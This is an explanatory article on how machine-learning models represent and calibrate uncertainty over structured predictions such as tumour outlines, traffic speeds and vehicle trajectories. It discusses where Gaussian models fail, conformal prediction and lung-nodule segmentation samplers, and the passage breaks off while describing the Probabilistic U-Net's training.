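# Representing uncertainty over complex predictions: tumour shapes, traffic networks and the paths of many road users

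## What it means to be uncertain about a whole shape, network or scene

In structured prediction, a machine-learning model predicts an object with many interdependent parts rather than a single label or number. A program that reads medical scans may have to predict a tumour's location, surface shape and size. A traffic-management system may have to predict the volume and speed of traffic at each location in a road network. A self-driving vehicle needs to predict the paths of the vehicles, cyclists, skateboarders and pedestrians around it. These examples come from the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda for using machine learning in physical systems whose failure can harm people. A committee chaired by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania wrote it mainly for researchers in industry and universities.

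A list of probabilities is enough to express uncertainty about a single label, and a bell curve or an interval is often enough for a single number. But the committee observed that each new problem involving outlines, networks or sets of paths seems to need a new representation. The pragmatic solution is to write the prediction as a list of numbers and put a multivariate Gaussian over the list. This bell-shaped distribution has a mean for each number and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together in a straight-line relation. The committee judged the Gaussian "often a poor fit to the joint distribution of the predictions", but offered no measurements in support.

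Two entries in its list of open problems follow from this. Research Gap 6 is the lack of a general methodology for representing uncertainty over complex predictions. Research Gap 7 is the lack of one for calibrating such representations, which means making the stated probabilities match what happens after deployment.

### Why probabilities for the parts are not enough

A marginal distribution gives the probabilities for one part of a prediction on its own, such as a 0.5 probability that a particular voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) is tumour. A joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of values across all the parts. Every marginal can be calculated from the joint distribution by addition, but the joint distribution cannot be recovered from the marginals alone.

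Suppose that ten segments make up the boundary of a tumour and that each has a 50% chance of being diseased. If the segments are independent, the chance that all ten are diseased is (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. But if all ten depend on one unknown fact, such as whether the grey rim on the scan is tumour or harmless swelling, then either all of them are diseased or none are, and the chance is 1/2. The chance could also be zero, if disease on one side of the tumour always means that the other side is healthy.

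| How the segments go together | Chance for each segment | Chance that all ten are diseased | Chance that none is | Expected number diseased | Standard deviation of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1/2 | 1/1024 | 1/1024 | 5 | 1.6 |
| All stand or fall together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Five are diseased exactly when the other five are healthy | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A map that colours each voxel by its probability shows a uniform 50% in every row, but the right treatment differs between rows. A biopsy of one segment reveals the state of the whole boundary if all ten segments are always in the same state, but it gives no information about the other nine if the segments are independent.

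The segments that always share the same state also have two modes, or separate clusters of likely outcomes. Either all of them are diseased or none are, so the average outcome of five diseased segments never happens. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018) give an everyday example in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, where a patch of fur visible under a sofa may belong to a cat or a dog. A pixel-wise model makes each pixel 50% cat and 50% dog, even though all the fur belongs to one animal or the other.

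The standard method in segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel or voxel of an image (for instance as tumour or not tumour), nevertheless assumes independence. Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation* that a conventional network outputs a probability for each pixel, and that the probability of a whole mask is the product of these. Random masks from such a model lack coherence because each pixel's label is drawn independently of its neighbours' labels.

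Assuming that voxels are independent can greatly change the probability of disease calculated for each one. *The clinical target distribution* (2018), a proposal for radiotherapy planning, lets a physician draw nested shells around a tumour and state the probability that disease extends beyond each shell. It then converts these into probabilities for individual voxels by treating the voxels as independent, which it justifies as reasonable without further knowledge and common in models of tumour control. Suppose the outermost layer has 1,000 voxels and a 40% chance of containing any tumour. If the voxels are independent, each has about a 0.05% chance of containing tumour, since 0.9995^1000 is roughly 0.6. If the layer is either entirely diseased or entirely clear, each voxel has a 40% chance.

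Totals have a similar problem. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, warns of the false precision that comes from treating pixel errors as independent. If 10,000 pixels have errors of equal typical size, the typical error of their sum is 100 times that of one pixel when the errors are independent and largely cancel, but 10,000 times when they all move together.

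*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) works out the consequences for choices. Its example has two forecasters of a coin. The first thinks each toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, independently of the rest. The second thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that this is heads. Both give the next toss a 1/3 chance of tails, so no test on single tosses can tell them apart. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1/59,049, while the second gives it 1/3.

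Their other example involves a service that recommends two films to a customer who is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Film A almost surely pleases a customer with the first taste and almost never one with the second, and film B does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of being liked. Films C and D please both tastes moderately and have a 62% chance each. C and D are the better choices when judged one at a time, but as a pair they leave a chance of more than 10% that the customer likes neither, whereas A and B together are nearly certain to include a film the customer likes. Wen and colleagues also proved that when the forecast of the joint distribution is close to the best available one, a decision that maximises expected reward under that forecast loses little. On *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark of synthetic problems, methods differed clearly once they were evaluated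 on ten predictions jointly.

Not knowing the coin's bias also makes its tosses dependent, because each toss is then evidence about the next. If the bias were known, the tosses would be independent. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from ambiguity or chance in the data, such as a blurred edge on an ultrasound image. They call it epistemic when it comes from what the model has not learned, perhaps because it saw too few examples of a rare tumour. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty also tends to cause errors in many parts at once. For example, a network that has learned the wrong appearance for swelling may misplace a whole boundary rather than a few scattered segments.

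The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use the two terms for several different mathematical quantities. Valiuddin and colleagues regard the separation as largely theoretical once methods become complex. A safe decision has to account for the total uncertainty, whether or not the two kinds can be separated.

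### Four ways to write the uncertainty down

Four ways of representing uncertainty recur in medicine, traffic forecasting and automated driving: a probability density with a formula, a collection of sampled outcomes, a prediction set and a map of per-location probabilities. Their usefulness depends on what each lets a user compute.

A density with a formula, such as the multivariate Gaussian, assigns a relative likelihood to every possible outcome. A decision-maker can use it to compute the chance of any event and the expected result of any action. If one road turns out to be jammed, the formula can also be used to update the predicted speeds on neighbouring roads. All of this depends on the formula being right. A Gaussian, for example, has a single peak, so it cannot have one peak for each path of a car that will turn either left or right. The number of parameters is also a difficulty, since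 a full Gaussian for the speeds on 1,000 roads has 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances.

A generative sampler is a model that draws a collection of possible outcomes, each a complete mask, a complete set of speeds or a complete future of a street scene. The decision-maker computes the quantity of interest on each sample and looks at the spread of the results. Judge, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation for Echocardiography Clinical Metric Estimation via Contour Sampling*, do this for ultrasound images of the heart. Cardiologists want the ejection fraction, the share by which the left ventricle's volume falls between its fullest and its emptiest point. Judge and colleagues draw whole plausible contours and calculate the clinical measurements from each, because there is no clear way to turn pixel-wise uncertainty into uncertainty about that fraction. They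 use a statistical model of heart shapes to relate the points of a contour to one another, because points drawn separately would not form a valid outline and they considered a full covariance matrix for all the points numerically unstable.

Kohl and colleagues mention other uses for whole samples, such as passing them to the next step of a diagnosis, using them to suggest further tests, and letting an expert with additional information pick the right one. But a set of samples can miss rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. If an outcome has probability 1/1024, a set of 100 independent samples will miss it about nine times out of ten.

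A prediction set is a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a stated probability, called its coverage. For a tumour, it could be all outlines that stay within 4 millimetres of the predicted one. The set does not show how likely its members are relative to each other, so it gives no expected values, but a decision-maker can use it to choose the action whose worst outcome in the set is least bad. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that no other rule has a better worst case when the decision-maker knows only the set and its coverage. They also proved that well-designed sets contain all the information needed to secure the highest benefit that an action will reach with a given probability, such as 90%. Calibrated probabilities are the right basis for a decision-maker who wants the best average result, so the choice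 between a set and a distribution depends partly on attitude to risk.

A map of per-location probabilities gives only marginal probabilities, which are enough to calculate the expected value of any quantity that adds up over locations. For example, the expected volume of a tumour is the sum of the voxel probabilities multiplied by the volume of a voxel. *On the relationship between calibrated predictors and unbiased volume estimation* (2021) proves that the bias of this estimate cannot exceed the calibration error of the map. But marginal probabilities do not determine how far the true volume may be from the estimate, as the last column of the table shows. Similarly, according to *COMPASS* (2025), bounds on pixel-level errors may yield meaningless intervals for measurements that clinicians derive from the mask.

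Common metrics for grading uncertainty maps also treat voxels independently, so they ignore how the uncertainty is arranged in space. *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues, 2025) compares a map with uncertainty scattered evenly over the image and a map with uncertainty concentrated along anatomical boundaries, where a clinician would expect it. These metrics give both maps the same score.

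Most conversions between the representations work in only one direction. Samples can usually be drawn from a density. Averaging the samples gives a map and enclosing most of them gives a set, but the samples cannot be recovered from the map.

### Calibration, coverage and split conformal prediction

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the voxels to which it gives a 70% chance of tumour, 70% are tumour. When a model predicts single labels, fixing poor calibration can be simple. Temperature scaling, for instance, takes the network's raw scores for the labels, called logits, and divides them by one adjustable number before they are turned into probabilities. Because only one number has to be fitted, a small batch of labelled cases is enough. For more complex representations, the National Academies committee found only ad hoc practice,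 which is the subject of Gap 7.

A forecast can be calibrated for each part without being calibrated for the whole. For example, the uniform 50% map of the ten segments is perfectly calibrated in every row of the table. A calibrated forecast can also be nearly useless, such as one that gives every patient the average rate of disease. Researchers therefore also grade forecasts with a proper scoring rule, whose expected score is best when the forecast equals the true distribution.

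Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set the size of its prediction sets, without changing the model. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained model and labelled cases that were not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses 500 cases as an example. For a tumour outline and a coverage of 90%, the procedure could run as follows.

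1. Score the past errors. The user picks a rule that reduces the mismatch between prediction and truth to one number, here the greatest distance between the predicted and the true boundary, and computes it for all 500 cases.
2. Take a quantile. The user sorts the scores and reads off the 451st smallest. In general the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α the tolerated rate of error. Suppose the result is 4 millimetres.
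3. Form the set. For a new patient, the set contains every outline whose score against the prediction is at most 4 millimetres.

If the new case is statistically like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The guarantee follows because the score is among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, slightly more than 90%. It doesn't depend on the model or on the form of the distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that coverage holds even for an extremely poor model and a small sample, but the sets then become large and possibly infinite. With fewer than nine past cases, a 90% set has to include every outcome.

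The choice of score determines whether the sets are useful and, for a structured prediction, what the guarantee covers. If an engineer builds a separate 90% set for each of ten boundary segments, the chance that all ten are right is 90% if the errors always occur together, 35% if they are independent, and zero if they never occur together. Basing the score on the largest error anywhere on the boundary makes the 90% guarantee apply to the whole outline.

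Another option is to target the measurement the clinician needs. *ConRad* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) built conformal intervals for measurements of shape, brightness and texture computed from predicted masks. Across five collections of two-dimensional medical images, 170 of 171 measurements reached an average coverage of at least 90%. A map of pixel probabilities helped to narrow these intervals, although it cannot replace them. Uncertainty near the boundary contributed more than the other three kinds of information the method used. Each measurement had its own interval, so the method does not guarantee that the intervals for several measurements of one patient will all contain the true values at once.

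Coverage is an average over cases, so sets that contain the truth for 95% of easy patients and 70% of hard ones still reach 90% overall if four patients in five are easy. The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that reordering the past and new cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). Cheung and colleagues caution that a new hospital scanner can break this condition. A sequence of traffic speeds can also break it, because the order carries information. In practice, according to *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026), users need calibration scores that represent the scores that will occur in deployment. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) sets out conditions under which coverage falls at most slightly below its target even when the data are not exchangeable.

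## The multivariate Gaussian, tested on motorway drivers

The National Academies committee called the multivariate Gaussian a poor fit but did not measure how poor. Researchers have since tested it on drivers and pedestrians and found that it describes common errors tolerably but rare ones badly. It also fails when a prediction has several distinct outcomes, even when those outcomes are common. Engineers keep using it because few other distributions make the calculations so easy.

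### What the formula makes easy

For a prediction x made of d numbers, the density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−D²/2), where D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the list of means. Σ is the covariance matrix, a d × d table with the variance of each number on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. |Σ| is its determinant. D, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance between x and the mean, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. Points with the same D have the same density, so in two dimensions the contours are ellipses.

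To draw a sample, a program factors Σ into LLᵀ, where L (the Cholesky factor) has only zeros above its diagonal. It then draws a vector ε of d independent standard normal numbers and computes μ + Lε, which takes one matrix multiplication.

Conditioning, or updating the forecast once some of the numbers become known, also has an exact formula. If the known numbers K equal a, the unknown numbers U still have a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ_U + Σ_UK Σ_KK⁻¹ (a − μ_K) and covariance Σ_UU − Σ_UK Σ_KK⁻¹ Σ_KU. Suppose the forecast speed on each of two neighbouring roads is 60 km/h, with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, and the two speeds have a correlation of 0.8. If a detector on the first road reads 40 km/h, the expected speed on the second falls to 44 km/h and its standard deviation to 6 km/h.

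Risk formulas are just as short. Any weighted sum of the numbers, such as the total delay along a route, has a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so a standard table gives the chance that it exceeds a limit. For a position in two dimensions, the chance that D is at most r is 1 − exp(−r²/2), or 39%, 86% and 99% for r = 1, 2 and 3. A planner can draw the 99% ellipse around a pedestrian's predicted position and keep the vehicle out of it.

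A neural network can learn to output μ and Σ for each input. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the density, which is ½ log|Σ| + ½ D² plus a constant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that a large predicted variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the logarithmic term, so widening the forecast lowers the loss only where the target is unpredictable. This loss is a proper scoring rule, so with enough data a flexible network recovers the true distribution if it is Gaussian. Otherwise, the network learns the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, even if it looks very different from the true distribution.

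### Where the bell shape misleads

Suppose a car approaching a fork is equally likely to end up 5 metres left or 5 metres right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres around each point. Its position has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5² + 0.5² = 25.25, so the overall standard deviation is about 5 metres.

| Where the car ends up | True probability | Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
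|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m of the centre | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16% |
| Within 1 m of either of the two end points | 95% | 19% |
| More than 8 m from the centre | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 11% |

The most likely position under the Gaussian is the divider between the two roads, where the car will almost never be. A planner that relied on the Gaussian would brake for a car on the divider and underestimate the danger on both branches by a factor of five.

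A mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of several bell curves that each have their own mean, fits this example exactly with two components. Mucsányi and colleagues note that mixtures can approximate almost any density if they have enough components. For large outputs, the number needed can become unmanageable. Ten parts with two independent options each already have 1,024 combinations. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a program that fills in a missing patch of a photograph, where a Gaussian centred on one plausible filling also gives high density to implausible ones.

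The Gaussian's tails are also a problem. They are symmetric, so arriving 40 minutes early is as likely as arriving 40 minutes late, and they are very thin. *MMCAformer* (2026), a method for forecasting traffic speeds, found that a Student-t distribution fitted its errors better than a Gaussian. The Student-t is a bell curve whose tails grow heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls, and the fitted value was below 3 on every freeway. With exactly 3 degrees of freedom, about one error in 310 lies more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with one in 1.7 million under a Gaussian.

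One cause of heavy tails is that errors vary little in some periods and widely in others. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) examined the errors of two path predictors on motorway, city and unstructured urban traffic. A model with two states, each with its own Gaussian, described the errors best. One state covered routine driving, and the other covered dense traffic, hidden road users or abrupt manoeuvres. Pooling a narrow and a wide Gaussian gives a sharper peak and heavier tails than any single Gaussian has. Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution can help. In *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026), a Student-t did better than a Gaussian in most settings on two real-world datasets, although the Gaussian sometimes had the lower mean squared error.

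Covariance captures only straight-line relations. If a car will drive exactly 50 metres in a straight line, at an unknown angle of up to 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead, its possible end points form an arc. The sideways distance determines the forward distance, but their covariance is zero because deviations to the left and right cancel out. The two distances are therefore independent in a Gaussian fitted to these end points, and part of its ellipse lies beyond 50 metres, where the car cannot be.

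In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) avoid some of this by placing the Gaussian on a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turn. They draw samples and run each through equations of vehicle motion, so every sampled path obeys them. But they then summarise the sampled positions at each moment by a mean and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix, which describes an ellipse even when the positions form an arc.

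A Gaussian also cannot respect hard limits, because its density is above zero everywhere. If the forecast for a quiet road is 10 vehicles in the next few minutes with a standard deviation of 8, the Gaussian gives an 11% chance of a negative number of vehicles. It can also place a car inside a wall. A standard remedy for limits on single numbers is to put the Gaussian on the values before the network's last step, which squeezes them into the permitted range. In segmentation, those values are the logits. *Learning Structured Gaussians to Approximate Deep Ensembles* (Simpson, Vicente and Campbell, 2022) applies this remedy to maps of distance from the camera. Walls are harder to handle this way because they rule out combinations of coordinates and their positions change from scene to scene.

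The last fault is the size of the full covariance matrix, which has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries for d variables. A 192 × 192 × 192 scan of one patient has about 7.1 million voxels, so its matrix has about 2.5 × 10¹³ distinct entries and takes up 100 terabytes at four bytes each. The usual solution is to keep only the diagonal, which assumes that all errors are independent.

### The test on German motorways

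Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested how far the Gaussian can be trusted as events become rarer. They used the safety threshold δ, the chance of a safety violation that a planner accepts in each planning period. With 10-second periods and δ = 0.001, a violation would occur about every three hours. They estimated from US traffic statistics that the threshold for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷, and argued that automated vehicles need 10⁻⁸. The lowest threshold among the published planning methods they surveyed was 0.001.

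Their data came from highD, a collection of vehicle paths that drones filmed above German motorways. They cut the paths into 10-second pieces and used the first 2 seconds, along with the surrounding traffic, to predict the remaining 8. For each test path, they gathered training paths that stayed within 2 feet of it over the first 2 seconds and had similar surrounding traffic.

Cheng and colleagues deliberately made the task easy, so a model that failed it could not be expected to do well on the road. Every test situation had close matches in the training data. They gave the models each driver's target lane, which a real vehicle would have to guess. They also counted only errors in the first 2 seconds of the prediction, because a vehicle's planner would soon make a new plan.

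They then fitted a Gaussian and, for each threshold δ, drew the region that should contain all but a fraction δ of the paths. A test path that left its region counted as a violation. If human driving were Gaussian, the observed number of violations would equal the expected number at every threshold. The two roughly agreed for thresholds of 0.01 and above, but below that the Gaussian was highly inaccurate. It was therefore usable only down to about one event in a hundred, which is a million times more frequent than the target.

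Making the region larger is impractical. A region of five standard deviations, corresponding to a threshold of about 10⁻⁷, extended into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive alongside. A single bell curve has to cover both the drivers who keep to their lane, as nearly all do, and the few who swerve.

Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians did no better at low thresholds. This is weaker evidence against mixtures than it appears, because their main advantage is that they can represent different intentions, such as staying in lane or changing lane, and Cheng and colleagues had already removed that uncertainty by supplying the target lane. The remaining variation was among drivers heading for the same lane, and the extra Gaussians did not capture its rare extremes.

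An experiment with artificial data separated the effect of the distribution's shape from that of the amount of data. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 two-dimensional points and tested it on 10 million more from the same source. When the source was Gaussian, the fit was very good. With uniform noise added, the model became far too cautious at low thresholds. With symmetric but non-uniform noise, violations were about ten times as frequent as the model predicted. More training data did not help, because the error came from the assumed shape.

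Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which assumes no particular distribution and fits the smallest convex tube that contains a fraction 1 − δ of the training paths. On the motorway data it was much more accurate than the Gaussian for thresholds above 0.1, which suggests that the Gaussian's agreement was only rough even for common events. Its accuracy worsened quickly as the threshold fell, because hardly any paths lay outside the tube to show where its edge should be. They projected that a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data.

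Cheng and colleagues accept that engineers can combine several independent sensors so that no single one needs such a low failure rate, but they consider independence an unfair assumption for predictions of human behaviour. They would rather add prior knowledge about how drivers interact, for example that a driver who has signalled that they will yield will not then speed up to hit a merging car.

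Cheng and colleagues argued that a neural network which outputs a Gaussian can only do worse than their best fit, since it supplies the parameters of the same distribution. This assumes that the network has no useful information beyond the 2 seconds of movement and the surrounding traffic on which they matched the paths. A network that detected a turbulent spell from other signs could widen its forecast at the right moment. Their result also comes from one set of motorway recordings and dates from 2021, before most of the predictors now in use.

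### Later tests on pedestrians and vehicles

The most direct later check, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026), tested five networks that forecast pedestrians' movements over 4.8 seconds, with a two-dimensional Gaussian for each future position. If such forecasts are right, the values of D² follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives the 39%, 86% and 99% above. The paper also introduces a training loss that pushes D² towards this distribution. For Social-LSTM, a well-known pedestrian predictor, the averages over four scenes were as follows.

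| Region around the predicted position | Share of true positions if the Gaussian is right | Usual training | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D at most 1 | 39% | 54% | 48% |
| D at most 2 | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| D at most 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |

With the usual training, the inner ellipse held too many pedestrians and the outer one too few, a pattern that heavy tails produce. About 11% of pedestrians fell outside the outer ellipse, which should miss only 1%. The new loss roughly halved the excess. The networks overfitted on one small scene, which made these averages worse. On the most crowded scene, about 3% fell outside the outer ellipse with either loss.

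The misfit affected a simulated robot that used the forecasts to cross the crowd. With one predictor on the most crowded scene, the new loss cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 29% to 15%. With Social-LSTM on the smallest scene, however, collisions rose from 9% to 16% of only 44 runs. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues found that planning improved mainly where calibration had improved a lot, and that these improvements came with somewhat longer routes.

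For vehicles, many leading predictors already use mixtures, so researchers now compare shapes for the components. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) obtained better results with generalised Gaussians than with two other families of distributions. A generalised Gaussian replaces the square in the exponent with a power that can vary. A power of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and lower powers give a sharper peak and heavier tails. Their model achieved the best results on every metric of the motion-prediction benchmark from Waymo, the robotaxi company.

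Chugh and Dorn returned to the highD motorways in October 2026, predicting 5 seconds ahead from 3 seconds of history. They used conformal prediction to resize the Gaussian's ellipses on held-out data, rather than rely on the Gaussian's own percentages, and report that the ellipses could then reach the desired coverage. This corrects the size of the region at one chosen coverage level, separately for each moment of the path. It does not change the shape of the tails, so resizing an ellipse for 90% coverage does not make the Gaussian reliable for one-in-a-million events.

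### Covariances with structure

The problem of size has better solutions than the problem of shape. These work because errors in an image or a road map follow patterns, which a network can describe with far fewer numbers than a full covariance matrix contains.

Dorta, Vicente and colleagues (2018) were the first to train a network to predict such a covariance for images, in *Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks*. They worked with networks that reconstruct photographs of faces and tend to lose fine detail. A model with independent errors can only add white noise to the blurred face, so its samples never look real. Samples from their model, which had correlated errors, added plausible teeth and hair.

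Their network predicts the Cholesky factor of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero in the precision matrix means two pixels are independent once all the other pixels are known. Dorta and colleagues allowed non-zero entries in the factor only for nearby pairs of pixels, which reduced the output for a 64 × 64 image from 8,390,656 numbers to 102,400. Distant pixels can still be correlated through the chain of pixels between them. By the same arithmetic, neighbourhoods of 5 × 5 × 5 voxels would reduce the 2.5 × 10¹³ entries for the medical scan to about 450 million, which fits in a computer's memory.

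They checked the method on artificial curves whose true covariance they knew. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true distributions, which is zero for a perfect match, was 72 when errors were assumed to be independent and 3.6 with their model. The errors in this test were Gaussian by construction, so it shows that a network can learn a covariance matrix but not whether real errors are Gaussian.

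Simpson and colleagues used the same method to replace an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Each of their eight networks estimated the distance to every point in a street photograph. A single network, 24% larger than one member of the ensemble, learned to imitate all eight using a structured Gaussian. Its samples had smooth, large-scale variations like the ensemble's, whereas treating errors as independent produces what they call salt-and-pepper noise. Its average accuracy was slightly lower than the ensemble's.

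Because the distribution was Gaussian, the conditioning formula could also correct the whole map from the true distance at a few scattered pixels, measured for example by a laser scanner. An ensemble cannot easily do this. Simpson and colleagues also report that some samples looked implausible although the model gave them a high likelihood. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) has since used the same sparse factor to build a measure of similarity between images.

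*Uncertainty Matters* (Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to road maps that a car draws from its own sensors as it drives. Each lane line is a chain of points, and a badly calibrated camera that shifts one point sideways also shifts its neighbours. Because the paper's model accounts for these shared errors, its samples are smooth lines that a road could follow, rather than the zigzags that independent errors produce.

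The first version of the model predicted the full covariance matrix, but training was unstable and often produced matrices that were not valid covariances. The revised version predicts Σ = V + LLᵀ, where V is a diagonal matrix of independent errors and L has only 24 columns. Each column describes one way all the points move together, such as a sideways shift or a change of curvature. For a line with 100 coordinates, this takes 2,500 numbers instead of 10,000. Training begins with V alone and adds the correlations gradually.

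On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, all three mapping networks tested drew more accurate maps when their errors were modelled as correlated rather than independent. The gain was largest for a network that also maps lane centrelines, whose accuracy score rose from 0.52 to 0.59. A second network used this network's map and its uncertainty to predict six paths for each vehicle. The closest path ended an average of 0.66 metres from the vehicle's actual final position, compared with 0.74 metres with independent errors and 0.65 metres with a true map.

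Some of that gain comes from the new system's better use of the network's confidence that each lane line exists, rather than from the covariance. Gogoi and colleagues tested this change separately on another mapping network, where it accounted for nearly two-fifths of the improvement. Their method also models correlations only within each line, so it treats the errors in two neighbouring lanes as independent even when the same camera fault has shifted both.

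### When a Gaussian is enough

A structured covariance makes the Gaussian practical to compute and its samples coherent, but the distribution still has one peak and thin tails. It suits outputs that vary slightly around a single shape and stay far from hard limits. Good examples are the position of a lane line that the car has already detected and the distance to a visible road surface.

The Gaussian also suits decisions that depend only on averages and variances. The mean and variance of the delay on a route follow from μ and Σ alone, so they are correct for any distribution with that mean and covariance. A traffic controller who compares routes by average delay can therefore assume a Gaussian without changing the result. For a decision that depends on an event with a one-in-twenty chance, the Gaussian may be adequate if a check on held-out cases supports it.

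The covariance alone puts only a loose limit on how often rare events happen. For any distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of outcomes more than five standard deviations from the mean to at most 4%. For a Gaussian, that share is one in 1.7 million. The true share can be anywhere up to 4%, and only data on extreme cases or knowledge of their causes can narrow the range.

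A single Gaussian is the wrong choice when outcomes have several modes, for example when a pedestrian may either cross or wait. A mixture with one component per option works if there are only a few options.

Engineers can easily test the Gaussian assumption before relying on it by computing D² for held-out cases and comparing the results with the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, as Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues did for d = 2. With 1,000 independent cases, about ten should fall outside the 99% region, so thirty would be a clear warning. But 1,000 cases are far too few to check the predicted probability of a one-in-a-million event.

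## Lung nodules outlined by four radiologists

Radiologists often disagree about lung scans in a way that a single Gaussian cannot represent. On the same scan, two may outline a nodule, a small spot that may be an early cancer or something harmless, where two others mark nothing. Researchers have therefore built generative samplers that draw complete outlines, including empty ones, and many have tested them on the same collection of scans.

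### What the readers disagree about

The LIDC-IDRI collection (Lung Image Database Consortium and Image Database Resource Initiative) holds 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. Twelve radiologists took part, and four of them read each scan and outlined the lesions they considered abnormal. The data do not show who drew which outline, so, as *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) points out, the four sets of outlines have no consistent style from one image to the next. Outlines of the same nodule share no identifier either, so researchers have to match them by how close together they lie. *Level set image segmentation with velocity term learned from data* (2019) used this method and found 896 nodules that exactly four readers had outlined.

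Even when radiologists mark the same nodule, their outlines differ, because lung tissue has no sharp edges for them to follow. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which measures agreement between annotators, found that they could agree closely in three dimensions only for the most obvious nodules.

Most experiments use two-dimensional slices. The usual preparation, which Kohl and colleagues introduced, keeps a slice if at least one reader marked a nodule on it and adds an empty mask for each reader who did not. On average, 1.6 of the four masks are empty. A reader can get an empty mask on one slice despite having marked the same nodule on others. For example, if one reader's outline spans ten slices and another's only the middle eight, the second reader gets an empty mask on both end slices. The two-dimensional data therefore mix disagreement about whether a nodule exists with disagreement about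 where it ends.

In *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zepf, Frellsen and Feragen (2024) write each reader's outline as A = f(C, b, ε), where C is the true outline, b is the reader's bias and ε is random error in finding and drawing the edge. Bias can come from an ambiguous image, a personal drawing style or a lack of skill. If b is negligible, the average outline is a good estimate of C, and the spread around it mostly reflects random error.

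In a set of prostate scans with six outlines each, Zepf and colleagues found that a plain segmentation network reproduced the readers' entropy at each pixel as well as the more elaborate models or better. (Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no label, it ranges from zero when the answer is certain to one bit when both answers are equally likely.) The test set had only seven images. Pixel-wise entropy also depends only on each pixel's own probabilities, so the comparison does not show that errors along the prostate's edge are independent. For lung nodules, Zepf and colleagues advise against a network with a single output, because the readers' masks fall into distinct groups.

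### Drawing a whole outline from a few random numbers

The Probabilistic U-Net (Kohl et al., 2018) was the first widely used sampler for this problem. It adds a latent variable z to the U-Net, a segmentation network that condenses an image into coarse features and then restores them to full size. The variable z is a short list of random numbers (six for the lung scans) that selects one of the possible masks. Training repeats four steps.

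1. Pick an image X and one reader's mask Y.
2. Feed both to a helper network, the posterior, which outputs a Gaussian Q(z | X, Y) over the latent numbers. Draw z from it.
3. Copy z to every pixel, attach it to the U-Net's last features, and let a few small layers turn the result into a mask.
4. Adjust all the networks to reduce the loss −log P(Y | X, z) + β · KL(Q(z | X, Y) ‖ P(z | X)).

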